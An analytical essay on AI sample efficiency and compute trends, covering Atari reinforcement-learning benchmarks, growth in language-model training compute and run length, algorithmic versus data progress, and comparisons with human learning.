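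The split into halves is still less informative than it sounds. DQN would have needed 2.6 years to play 20 billion frames at its original speed, and its training curve gives little reason to expect much improvement. Later systems gained from billions of frames because their designers built them to learn from many games at once. Those gains required both the new methods and the extra play, so assigning them to only one is arbitrary. The other half also mixes better methods with larger networks and repeated training on the same frames, both of which take more compute. Both trends also measure doublings of a score, which Dorner elsewhere argues is hard to interpret.

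### Limits of the trend

The trend lines rest on few data points, especially the one for unlimited frames. For the C51 target, the record changed only once in three years, so one unusual result could have changed the estimate considerably. Dorner couldn't obtain training curves for MuZero, and leaving it out may have understated progress. But published curves often fell short of the best scores in the same papers, by an especially large margin for DQN. That made DQN's score easier to match and may have exaggerated progress.

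Most early teams wanted high final scores and had little reason to save frames, because frames were easy to generate. Their published curves may show more frames than their methods needed. When later teams tried to use fewer frames, some of the apparent improvement came from tuning.

Rainbow, a 2017 combination of several improvements to DQN, shows how large this effect can be. In 2019, two teams adjusted its settings for a small number of frames, mainly by updating the network more often, and its sample efficiency on a smaller set of games rose more than tenfold. The method was essentially the same, so a chart of sample efficiency could mislead readers into seeing two years of new ideas. One of the adjusted versions used 32 times as much compute per sample.

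Dorner found even faster trends in simulated control tasks, where the number of frames needed by systems that learned from images halved every 4 to 9 months. Dorner warns against extending such trends very far, since for one walking task the number of samples needed would have fallen to one within six and a half years.

More recent results at a fixed number of frames suggest that progress continued at a similar pace. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares systems after 10 million frames. The median score is 0.12 for DQN, 0.40 for Rainbow and 1.25 for DreamerV3, a 2023 system that practises inside a learned model of the game. DreamerV3's score is about ten times DQN's, equivalent to doubling roughly every 28 months. This comparison measures only sample efficiency, because the two systems use different amounts of compute.

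### Beating people in all 57 games

A system can have a high median score and still fail completely in some games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to pass the human reference in all 57 games, but the last game took 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented a successor, MEME, that passed the reference in every game within 390 million frames.

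The factor of 200 in the title is the ratio between those two totals, so it depends on the slowest game for each system. Game by game, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average and 35 times fewer in the median game, with savings ranging from 9-fold in *Road Runner* to 721-fold in *Skiing*. The result also depends on the version of the test. When the game software sometimes repeated the previous action instead of executing the chosen one, MEME needed 505 million frames.

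"200x faster" refers to the number of frames, not to hours or operations. MEME trained on four of Google's TPU v4 chips and used a fifth to choose actions in 128 parallel copies of the game. It collected about 12,970 frames per second, so 390 million frames would take about 8.4 hours, or 42 chip-hours across the five chips. Training separately on all 57 games would take about 2,400 chip-hours.

Kapturowski and colleagues describe MEME's hardware but not Agent57's, so we can't tell from their paper how much compute they saved. The saving was probably less than 200-fold, because MEME has a deeper network and replays its experience more often than Agent57 did. It samples each stored stretch of play six times on average, and because neighbouring stretches overlap by half, it trains on each decision about 12 times. Some other changes reduced compute, such as merging two of Agent57's networks into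 one.

The ranking of systems depends on the statistic:

| System | Frames per game | Games above human reference | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 2021 version | 200 million | 49 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Muesli | 200 million | 52 | 10.8 | 0.15 |
| MEME | 200 million | 54 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 11.9 | 1.19 |
| MuZero, 2019 version | 20 billion | 51 | 20.4 | 0 |
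| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 19.3 | 1.16 |

MEME, trained on 200 million frames, has the lowest median score of the three systems but beats people in more games than the other two. MuZero, trained on 20 billion frames, has the highest median in the table but learned nothing useful in its worst games. MuZero is therefore the better choice for getting the highest score in a typical game, but MEME is better if the system must be able to learn any of the games.

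A system can pass the human reference and still score far below the human world records. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* puts the average world record at about 1,230 times the reference on the normalised scale, while a system called LBC averages 112 times. On another scale, where 100% is the world record and very high scores are capped, LBC has a median of 65% and Agent57 has 44%.

### The two-hour test

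Even 390 million frames amount to 75 days of continuous play. The Atari 100k test measures learning from only about two hours of play per game. It covers 26 games, chosen because they don't demand advanced exploration. Kapturowski and colleagues object that this limit encourages researchers to focus on games where rewards are easy to find, and that two hours may be too short to learn some games from scratch.

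Scores on this test rose quickly and then more slowly. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 0.14 for SimPLe in 2019, 1.09 for EfficientZero in 2021 and 1.29 for the paper's own system, also called EfficientZero V2, in 2024.

The paper says that EfficientZero V2 achieves superhuman performance within two hours of play, and both its mean of 2.43 and its median support this. But its scores are above the human reference in only 15 of the 26 games. The results vary enormously: it scores about 13.8 in *Breakout* and 12.4 in *Demon Attack*, but 0.05 in *Seaquest* and 0.001 in *Private Eye*. *Breakout* and *Demon Attack* alone supply more than a third of the total behind the mean. (The individual scores printed in the paper actually give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so the published averages may come from slightly different data.)

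In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, EfficientZero V2 earned no points. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that the game gives a reward only after a complete crossing, so a system that starts by acting randomly will almost never receive one. Some systems that are much weaker overall do better in this game. CURL (2020) has a median of 0.18 across the 26 games but earned 26.7 points in *Freeway*, close to the human reference of 29.6.

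Newer systems have not clearly overtaken EfficientZero V2. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest median score among 12 methods, but its comparison leaves out both versions of EfficientZero. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a record score for its system, TWISTER, but only among methods that learn a model of the game and don't use look-ahead search. That excludes EfficientZero V2, which uses look-ahead search to simulate several possible continuations before each decision.

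| System | Year | Mean | Median | Games above human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |
| TWISTER | 2025 | 1.62 | 0.77 | – |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 | – |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 |

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") combines a large network with heavy replay. Its mean score is well above the 2026 method's, but its median is lower. The interquartile means are almost equal, at 1.05 for BBF and 1.07 for the 2026 method. EfficientZero V2's interquartile mean would be about 1.3, judging by its individual game scores.

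Small differences in these tables may be noise. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 1.14 for STORM, a 2023 system, when rerun with its official code, while other papers list 1.27. In *NASDAQ* (2026), five runs of SPR, an older method, averaged 180 points in *Bank Heist*, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 432. A gain of a few percentage points on this test therefore shows very little unless it is based on many runs.

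### Hours of training for two hours of play

All systems on the two-hour test get the same number of decisions, but their training time and compute differ widely. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) presents SGF, which trains in 1.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, less time than the two hours of play would last. This speed comes with weaker performance, a median score of only 0.15 in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

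Training times from other papers are hard to compare with this because teams use different chips. The SGF paper roughly adjusts for this by assuming that an A100 is twice as fast as the older V100, and a V100 twice as fast as a P100. By that rule, SGF would need three hours on a V100. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports about 3.5 hours per game on Nvidia 4090 cards for a single model that learns all the games and averages 1.10. Training ran on several cards in parallel, so the compute can't be calculated from the hours alone.

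Other teams have aimed to match existing scores with less computing. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes EMERALD, a system that learns a model of the game. Its overall scores are comparable to those of two earlier systems of this kind, but it trains more efficiently. All three systems use the same 100,000 decisions, so a chart of sample efficiency would not show this improvement.

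In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) measured what it takes to improve BBF without giving it more play. They trained five copies of its network together and averaged their predictions of future reward. They also tried a single network about as large as the five combined.

| Version | Parameters | Interquartile mean | GPU-hours relative to BBF |
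|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| One larger network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| Five networks | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

Enlarging the network used 14 times as much chip time and made the score worse, probably because the network fitted its small store of experience too closely. The five networks scored 14% higher than BBF but used about eight times the chip time. Much of the extra chip time is spent having all five networks evaluate the training data for each network, which takes 25 evaluations compared with one for BBF.

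Feigenbaum and colleagues had enough compute for only two updates per decision, whereas BBF does best with eight. BBF's published interquartile mean of 1.05 is higher than that of the five networks. The extra compute may therefore have been better used for more updates than for more networks, although the two results come from different teams' runs. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect more updates to help the five networks too, but this would take even more compute.

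### The hardest games

Some Atari games remain difficult even with much more play. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested a system called Wayfarer on ten games that require a lot of exploration or reward actions only long afterwards. Wayfarer plays one copy of the game at a time, as a robot with a single body would have to. After 200 million frames, its median was 0.69, similar to DreamerV3's. Neither system scored above zero in *Pitfall!*, nor did the two older systems in the comparison.

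MEME passed the human reference in all ten games within 390 million frames, but it ran 128 copies of each game at once. Its result isn't directly comparable with Wayfarer's, because Wayfarer had about half as many frames and its games sometimes ignored the chosen action. Even so, a frame count should come with the number of parallel copies, because a developer who can run only one may be unable to use a method that depends on many.

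Wayfarer learns options, which are skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. Lintunen and Machado compared it with a version without options after 100 million frames. With options, the median score was 2.51 times as high, the interquartile mean 1.44 times and the mean 1.21 times. Researchers could therefore report a 151% improvement using the median or a 21% improvement using the mean, both from the same runs.

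One of these skills also helps explain the near-zero scores in *Private Eye* on the two-hour test. The player, a detective, must find a gun, which takes about 600 correct decisions in sequence. After 6% of its training, or 12 million frames, Wayfarer had an option that reached the gun. The two-hour test allows only one-thirtieth as many frames.

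## How fast training runs are growing, by each measure

The largest Atari projects used more and more frames even as the number needed to reach a fixed score fell. Language models follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. Developers put more compute, text and time into their largest runs each year, while better methods and data reduce the amount needed to reach a given level of performance.

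Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, defined here as the five largest at any time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For language models in general, it estimates that datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, a figure it gives alongside a table that starts in 2010. Its analysis of 38 models finds that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Among all notable models, which include those that many researchers cite or many people use, it finds that run length has grown only 1.2-fold a year since 2010.

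| Measure | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Dataset size | language models | 2010 to 2025 | 3.7× | 6.4 months |
| Length of run | frontier language models | since 2020 | 1.4× | 25 months |
| Length of run | notable models | since 2010 | 1.2× | 46 months |

The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log(growth per year). Small differences in these rates compound quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 3,125-fold in five years, which matches what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects, roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030. If it grows fourfold a year, it increases only 1,024-fold.

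### Why the rates don't combine

Dividing the growth in compute (5-fold a year) by the growth in data (3.7-fold a year) gives 35% a year, which is not a reliable growth rate for model size, even though training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The data figure covers small models as well as large ones and goes back to a time when many datasets held less than a million words. The largest datasets have grown more slowly since 2020. Epoch AI lists 370 billion data points for GPT-3 in May 2020 and 36 trillion for the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The data figures also count each sample once, while compute depends on how many samples are processed, including repeats.

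The division does work for two models with known figures. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens with 175 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 processed 15.6 trillion with 405 billion. Tokens rose by a factor of 52 and parameters by a factor of 2.3, so compute should have risen by a factor of 120. Epoch AI's compute figures give a factor of 123. Over the four years between the models, compute grew 3.2-fold a year, tokens 2.6-fold and parameters 1.2-fold. Compute grew more slowly than the fivefold trend partly because GPT-3 was the largest language model of its time, while Llama 3.1 used less compute than Google's Gemini Ultra.

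The frontier growth rates for compute and run length cover similar models and the same period, so the first can be divided by the second. This gives 5 / 1.4 = 3.6, the annual growth factor for operations per day of training. Dividing by the 1.2-fold figure for notable models would give 4.2, but that ratio has no clear meaning because the two rates cover different sets of models.

Costs provide another check on the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, each dollar buys 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as many operations as it did the year before. Epoch AI separately estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

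### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Another analysis by Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Among the ten largest models at any time, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of runs by 1.53. Total training compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year.

These factors multiply, so their shares of the growth have to come from logarithms. If the number of chips quadruples while their speed doubles, compute rises eightfold, or three doublings. The number of chips accounts for two of the doublings and chip speed for one, so their shares are two-thirds and one-third. The same method works for any growth rates:

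| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.344 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65× | 1.294 | 100% (before rounding) |

The three growth rates multiply to 3.65, which is lower than the measured growth of 4.17 because developers publish different details for different models, so each rate comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. The difference from 4.17 is well within the uncertainty.

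Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates suggest that utilisation grew about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for about 7% of total growth. The shares also depend somewhat on which models are included. With the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the current fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Over five years, compute would grow about 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold.

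### The nine-month limit

Runs may stop getting longer for economic reasons. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who must finish a model by a fixed date with a fixed budget. Starting earlier allows more training time, while starting later lets the developer buy better chips and use better methods. Beyond some run length, the developer gains more by delaying the start than by training for longer.

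Let g be the rate at which chips and methods improve together, and L the length of the run. Starting L years before the deadline means using chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than those available at the deadline. The useful compute is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. In its newer analysis, Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and that better methods reduce the compute needed for the same performance threefold a year. The rate g is therefore ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, it expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

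The formula also shows that the limit is not a sharp one:

| Length of run | Useful compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer who trains for a year loses only 6% compared with the ideal, and might accept that loss if there is another reason to train longer, such as a shortage of chips or power.

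The result depends heavily on which improvements a developer would miss by starting early. In the 2022 calculation, which used slower rates of progress, better chips alone gave a limit of 3.6 years. Including better methods reduced it to 1.2 years, and including rising budgets reduced it to 6.5 months. But a developer with a rising budget can add new chips during a run. In May 2026, the team added a case in which developers do this but keep the methods they started with, which gave a limit of 10.2 months.

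A commenter on *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save their models during training and can resume with better methods. If they could adopt every improvement this way, only progress in chips would matter, and the limit on a run's length at Epoch AI's newer rates would be 3.3 years. But when the methods have changed a lot, starting again can work better than continuing an old run. Rerun, the version of OpenAI Five trained from scratch, beat the original with far fewer resources.

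The calculation also assumes that the developer buys the chips for one run. With rented chips, it would make sense to wait and then use more of them for less time, though the critical batch size limits how much this can shorten a run.

Published run lengths are not yet approaching nine months. According to Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Gemini Ultra 100, Mistral Large 104, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 92 and Llama 3.1 89. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used far more compute than any of these but took 90 days. If run lengths had grown 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days. The longest language model run in the table is Falcon-180B's in 2023, which also took 180 days, but that model used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

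The table's latest entry is from July 2025, so it can't show whether runs have become longer since then. That entry, LG's EXAONE 4.0, took 133 days to train but used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. Epoch AI's overview from November 2026 still lists longer training as a source of growth but doesn't give the length of any new run. If run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028, a year later than Epoch AI's central estimate.

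### How AlphaGo Zero bends the trend

Estimates of compute growth also depend on which systems researchers include. In 2018, OpenAI selected well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero, near the end of the series, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, near the start.

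In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2010 and 2022, or grew about 4.3-fold a year. They also cite an analysis by Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time had risen to more than two years.

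AlphaGo Zero makes growth look faster when it comes at the end of a series and slower when it comes at the beginning. Sevilla and colleagues dealt with this by treating the largest systems since late 2015 as a separate trend. Training compute for these systems started at a much higher level but doubled only every 9.9 months. The team chose the systems partly by intuition and says it isn't confident in the distinction.

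In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute of frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 if it left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind system from 2017, and 3.3-fold a year if it included them. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,300-fold at the first rate and about 390-fold at the second. When Epoch AI fitted a curve that allowed a sudden jump as well as a change in slope, the estimates rose to 4.8-fold a year without the two systems and 4.4-fold with them.

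Epoch AI prefers to leave out systems like AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went into playing games to generate data, not into updating parameters. Its table of run lengths lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, although OpenAI's factor of 300,000 implies about 1.4e23 and Lyzhov's comparison implies about 2e23. The table includes no explanation for this 200- to 300-fold difference, but the smaller figure probably covers only the parameter updates, since self-play in AlphaZero's chess training used more compute than the updates by a similar factor.

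By the smaller figure, AlphaGo Zero isn't an outlier at all. An image recognition system from three months earlier, listed as JFT, used 8.4e20 FLOP. The next table shows how the doubling time since AlexNet depends on the system at the other end:

| Last system in the series | Compute relative to AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), OpenAI's figure | 300,000× | 3.3 months |
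| AlphaGo Zero (2017), Epoch AI's smaller figure | 1,400× | 5.8 months |
| GNMT, Google's translation system (2016) | 14,000× | 3.5 months |
| Xception, an image recognition system (2016) | 940× | 4.9 months |

Self-play therefore isn't the only possible cause of OpenAI's steep trend, since GNMT, which didn't use self-play, gives nearly the same doubling time. But the compute estimate for GNMT is uncertain. To allow for the larger dataset behind the finished product, OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100.

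The chart should include self-play if it is meant to show how much hardware a developer needed, because AlphaGo Zero couldn't have learned without those games. Counting only the parameter updates is more suitable for comparing how much compute systems use to learn from each sample. The compute for AlexNet similarly excludes the work of taking and labelling its photographs.

The same rule should apply to language models. Rollouts in reinforcement learning also generate data, so a chart that includes them but leaves out AlphaGo Zero's games is inconsistent. Counting rollouts made little difference for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took very little compute. It will matter more for models whose developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

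### Measuring progress in methods

The argument about the nine-month limit relied on the assumption that the compute needed for the same performance falls to about a third each year. The best-known estimate of this rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on an older text collection called the Penn Treebank. They recorded each model's loss, number of parameters, number of training tokens and publication date.

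They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that parameters (N) and tokens (D) both become more useful over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(nt)

effective data = D × e^(dt)

Here t is the publication date in years, and the fit determines n and d. If a model from 2022 has a lower loss than one from 2016 with the same parameters and tokens, the difference counts as progress under the formula. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The fitted rate is about 0.99 per year, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. Epoch AI rounds the central estimate of 2.7-fold to 3-fold.

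By this method, progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth as much as 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute supplied 58% of the combined increase. Ho and colleagues caution that their data don't directly show a 22,000-fold saving, and they don't think modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one.

*Progress* here includes anything that lowers the loss apart from more parameters or tokens. Ho and colleagues say they can't tell whether it comes from higher-quality text or from models learning more from the same text. This is a serious gap, because nearly all the progress they measured was in how efficiently models use data. Between a 2012 model and GPT-3, they attribute 17% of the improvement to more efficient use of data, only 2% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

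*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's general capability from many tests, then looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. In one group of 12 models with similar capability, the compute needed fell about fivefold a year. This is faster than the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, but the two estimates cover different tests and models.

### Where the gains come from

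Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual improvements. They trained small transformers and replaced modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

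The team then found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. When they required a lower loss, which takes more compute, the advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 times. They extrapolated it to 352 times at the compute of notable models in 2023. Using more text for each parameter, as Chinchilla did, added a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other improvements added 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

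The paper's unrounded total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold each year from 2012 to 2023. The switch to transformers and the better balance between parameters and text account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times as large. Better data may explain part of the gap, since the experiments didn't test it.

These results depend on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope for LSTMs would greatly change the result at 2023 scale. Even so, they are a problem for any single rate of progress. If a better method helps more at larger scales, some of the measured progress comes from growth in compute, because the same ideas would have helped less without it.

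The rate also depends on the method used as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which they assume need half as much compute as ordinary ones. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes 63% more efficient each year, because the transformer's advantage keeps growing. But the series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its progress measured against them is zero. A different rate would also change the limit on run length, which would be 11.5 months if methods improved 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold.

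*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that most of the progress comes from data. It says that forecasters use the term "algorithmic progress" for whatever remains after they account for compute, which is misleading if much of the remainder is better text. It compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Beren suspects that Llama 2 would still do better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but hardly anyone tests for that. The apparent gain from better data therefore depends on whether the test resembles the data.

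Separating the two causes requires an experiment that varies them independently. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, reported one in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* in September 2026. They combined successive methods for building and training models, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with successive collections of text. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest drew on the whole web, using a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Better text explained most of the gain. Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models hardly mattered, and OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* notes that the study was relatively small and covered only pretraining.

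### How both claims can be true

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that it wasn't clear whether sample efficiency in training had improved much in recent years. Patel thinks AI has improved mainly because developers supply more and better data, including work by hundreds of human experts for each skill. Patel infers that data matter more than training methods because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training methods this way. The evidence is indirect, since competitors can also learn about methods from published papers or discover them independently.

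This claim may seem to conflict with a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for the same performance. But developers can save compute in several ways, and only some of them involve a system that learns more from each sample. Suppose the invented run from the first section, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, reaches a certain score. A year later, three developers reach the same score with a third of the compute:

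| | Tokens | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 20 billion | 1 billion | 1.2e20 FLOP |
| Better text, same method | 6.7 billion | 1 billion | 4e19 FLOP |
| Fewer operations per token | 20 billion | 333 million | 4e19 FLOP |
| Better method, same text | 6.7 billion | 1 billion | 4e19 FLOP |

All three developers have made training three times more compute-efficient. The developer with better text also used fewer samples, but the model would still need 20 billion tokens if trained on the original text. The developer who reduced the operations per token, for example with a mixture-of-experts model, needed as many samples as before. Only the developer with the better method got the model to learn more from the same text, and Patel doubts that there has been much improvement of this kind.

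Sample counts and compute can't distinguish the run with better text from the run with a better method, because the two have identical figures. Telling them apart takes an experiment like Patel and Han's, which tries old and new methods on the same text. The claims also concern different periods and skills. The estimate from Ho and colleagues ends in 2023 and measures how well models predict ordinary text, while Patel writes about recent models and mostly about professional skills.

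Epoch AI accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most progress in software may come from better data, and warns that changing some assumptions could shift its estimates by nearly a factor of ten. That uncertainty greatly affects some forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. They did so in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest progress in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

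Tadepalli's model is about the compute needed to run AI researchers, but its rate of progress comes largely from studies of training, such as the one by Ho and colleagues. Efficiency may improve at different rates in training and in running. For example, a developer who trains a smaller model on much more text can match a larger model's performance with less compute to run it, without making training more efficient.

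## Comparing AI training with human learning

People seem to learn from far less than AI systems do. A teenager can learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, and children become fluent in a language without reading the internet. Many writers conclude that people are thousands or even millions of times more sample-efficient than today's AI. But both the size and the direction of the gap depend on the unit:

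| Unit | Person | AI system | Which figure is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | about 200 million by age 18 | 36 trillion (Qwen3) | AI, 180,000 times |
| Information | 2.4e15 bits through the eyes by age 12 | 1.6e14 bits in 40 trillion tokens of text | person, 15 times |
| Compute | about 5.7e23 FLOP by age 18 | about 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | AI, about 900 times |
| Wall-clock time | 18 years | 90 days (Grok 3) | person, 73 times |

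The rows use different models because few developers publish all four figures. No row compares a person and a model at equal performance, which the definition of sample efficiency requires. People and models have different abilities. A frontier model can recall more facts in more languages than any 18-year-old, while an 18-year-old can do physical tasks such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Words

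Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. That comes to 210 million words over 18 years of 16 waking hours a day. Other estimates are lower. Young children hear a few million words from adults each year, which would mean tens of millions by age 12. The choice of estimate hardly matters here, because even a tenfold error would leave a gap between people and AI systems of more than a factor of 10,000.

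Part of the gap comes from breadth. A frontier model's training text covers law, chemistry and programming in many languages, more than any person learns. Patel argues that models are also inefficient at learning single skills. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers hire large numbers of experts to teach a model each skill, even after it has trained on trillions of tokens.

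### Information from the senses

Children learn language from more than words. They see a dog when someone says "dog", and they already know something about animals. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much information reaches a child through the eyes. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 1.15e15 bytes. That is about 57 times as much data as a text collection of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each.

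The essay on the sample efficiency gap that the first section introduced extends this estimate to age 12 and corrects it. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the changes above it:

| Assumption | Visual information by age 12 | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures, with 200 million waking seconds | 3.2e16 bits | 1.6e14 bits | 200 |
| 10 bits per second per fibre, not 80 | 4.0e15 bits | 1.6e14 bits | 25 |
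| The second eye adds only 20% | 2.4e15 bits | 1.6e14 bits | 15 |
| 40 trillion tokens, not 10 trillion | 2.4e15 bits | 6.4e14 bits | 4 |
| 4 bits per token, not 16 | 2.4e15 bits | 1.6e14 bits | 15 |

The lower rate per fibre comes from measurements of guinea pig retinas, which Koch and colleagues scaled up to human eyes in 2006. The second eye adds little because it sees nearly the same scene as the first. The last row allows for the predictability of text. English carries only about 1 bit of new information per character, and a token is about four characters long.

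The ratio of 15 is probably too high. The calculation reduces text to its unpredictable part but doesn't fully do the same for vision. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every morning receives millions of bits each time, and hardly any of them are new. If removing this repetition cut the visual total by a factor of more than 15, the text would contain more information than the child had seen. The calculation also leaves out the images and video that many frontier models learn from. Steven Byrnes, who objected to leaving AlphaZero's simulated games out of its sample count, has objected to this omission too.

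Patel gets the opposite result by counting sensory experience in tokens. By that count, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than a frontier model. A total of 100 billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second, or roughly one image a second if each image becomes 256 tokens. By the essay's figures, the eyes deliver 12 million bits per second, so each visual token would stand for about 46,000 bits, while a text token holds about 4. Neither count measures how much a child can learn from what it sees, because counting tokens treats a patch of an image as equal to a piece of a word, and counting bits treats the texture of a carpet as equal to a great many sentences.

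### Compute and time

To compare compute, one needs to know how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives most weight to an estimate based on synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and a signal passes through each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the range is

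1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s

1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are rates for running a brain, but people learn while their brains run, so multiplying a rate by the 5.7e8 seconds in 18 years gives a rough figure for training compute. At 1e15 FLOP/s, that figure is about 5.7e23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

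| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Over 18 years | Grok 4's compute relative to this |
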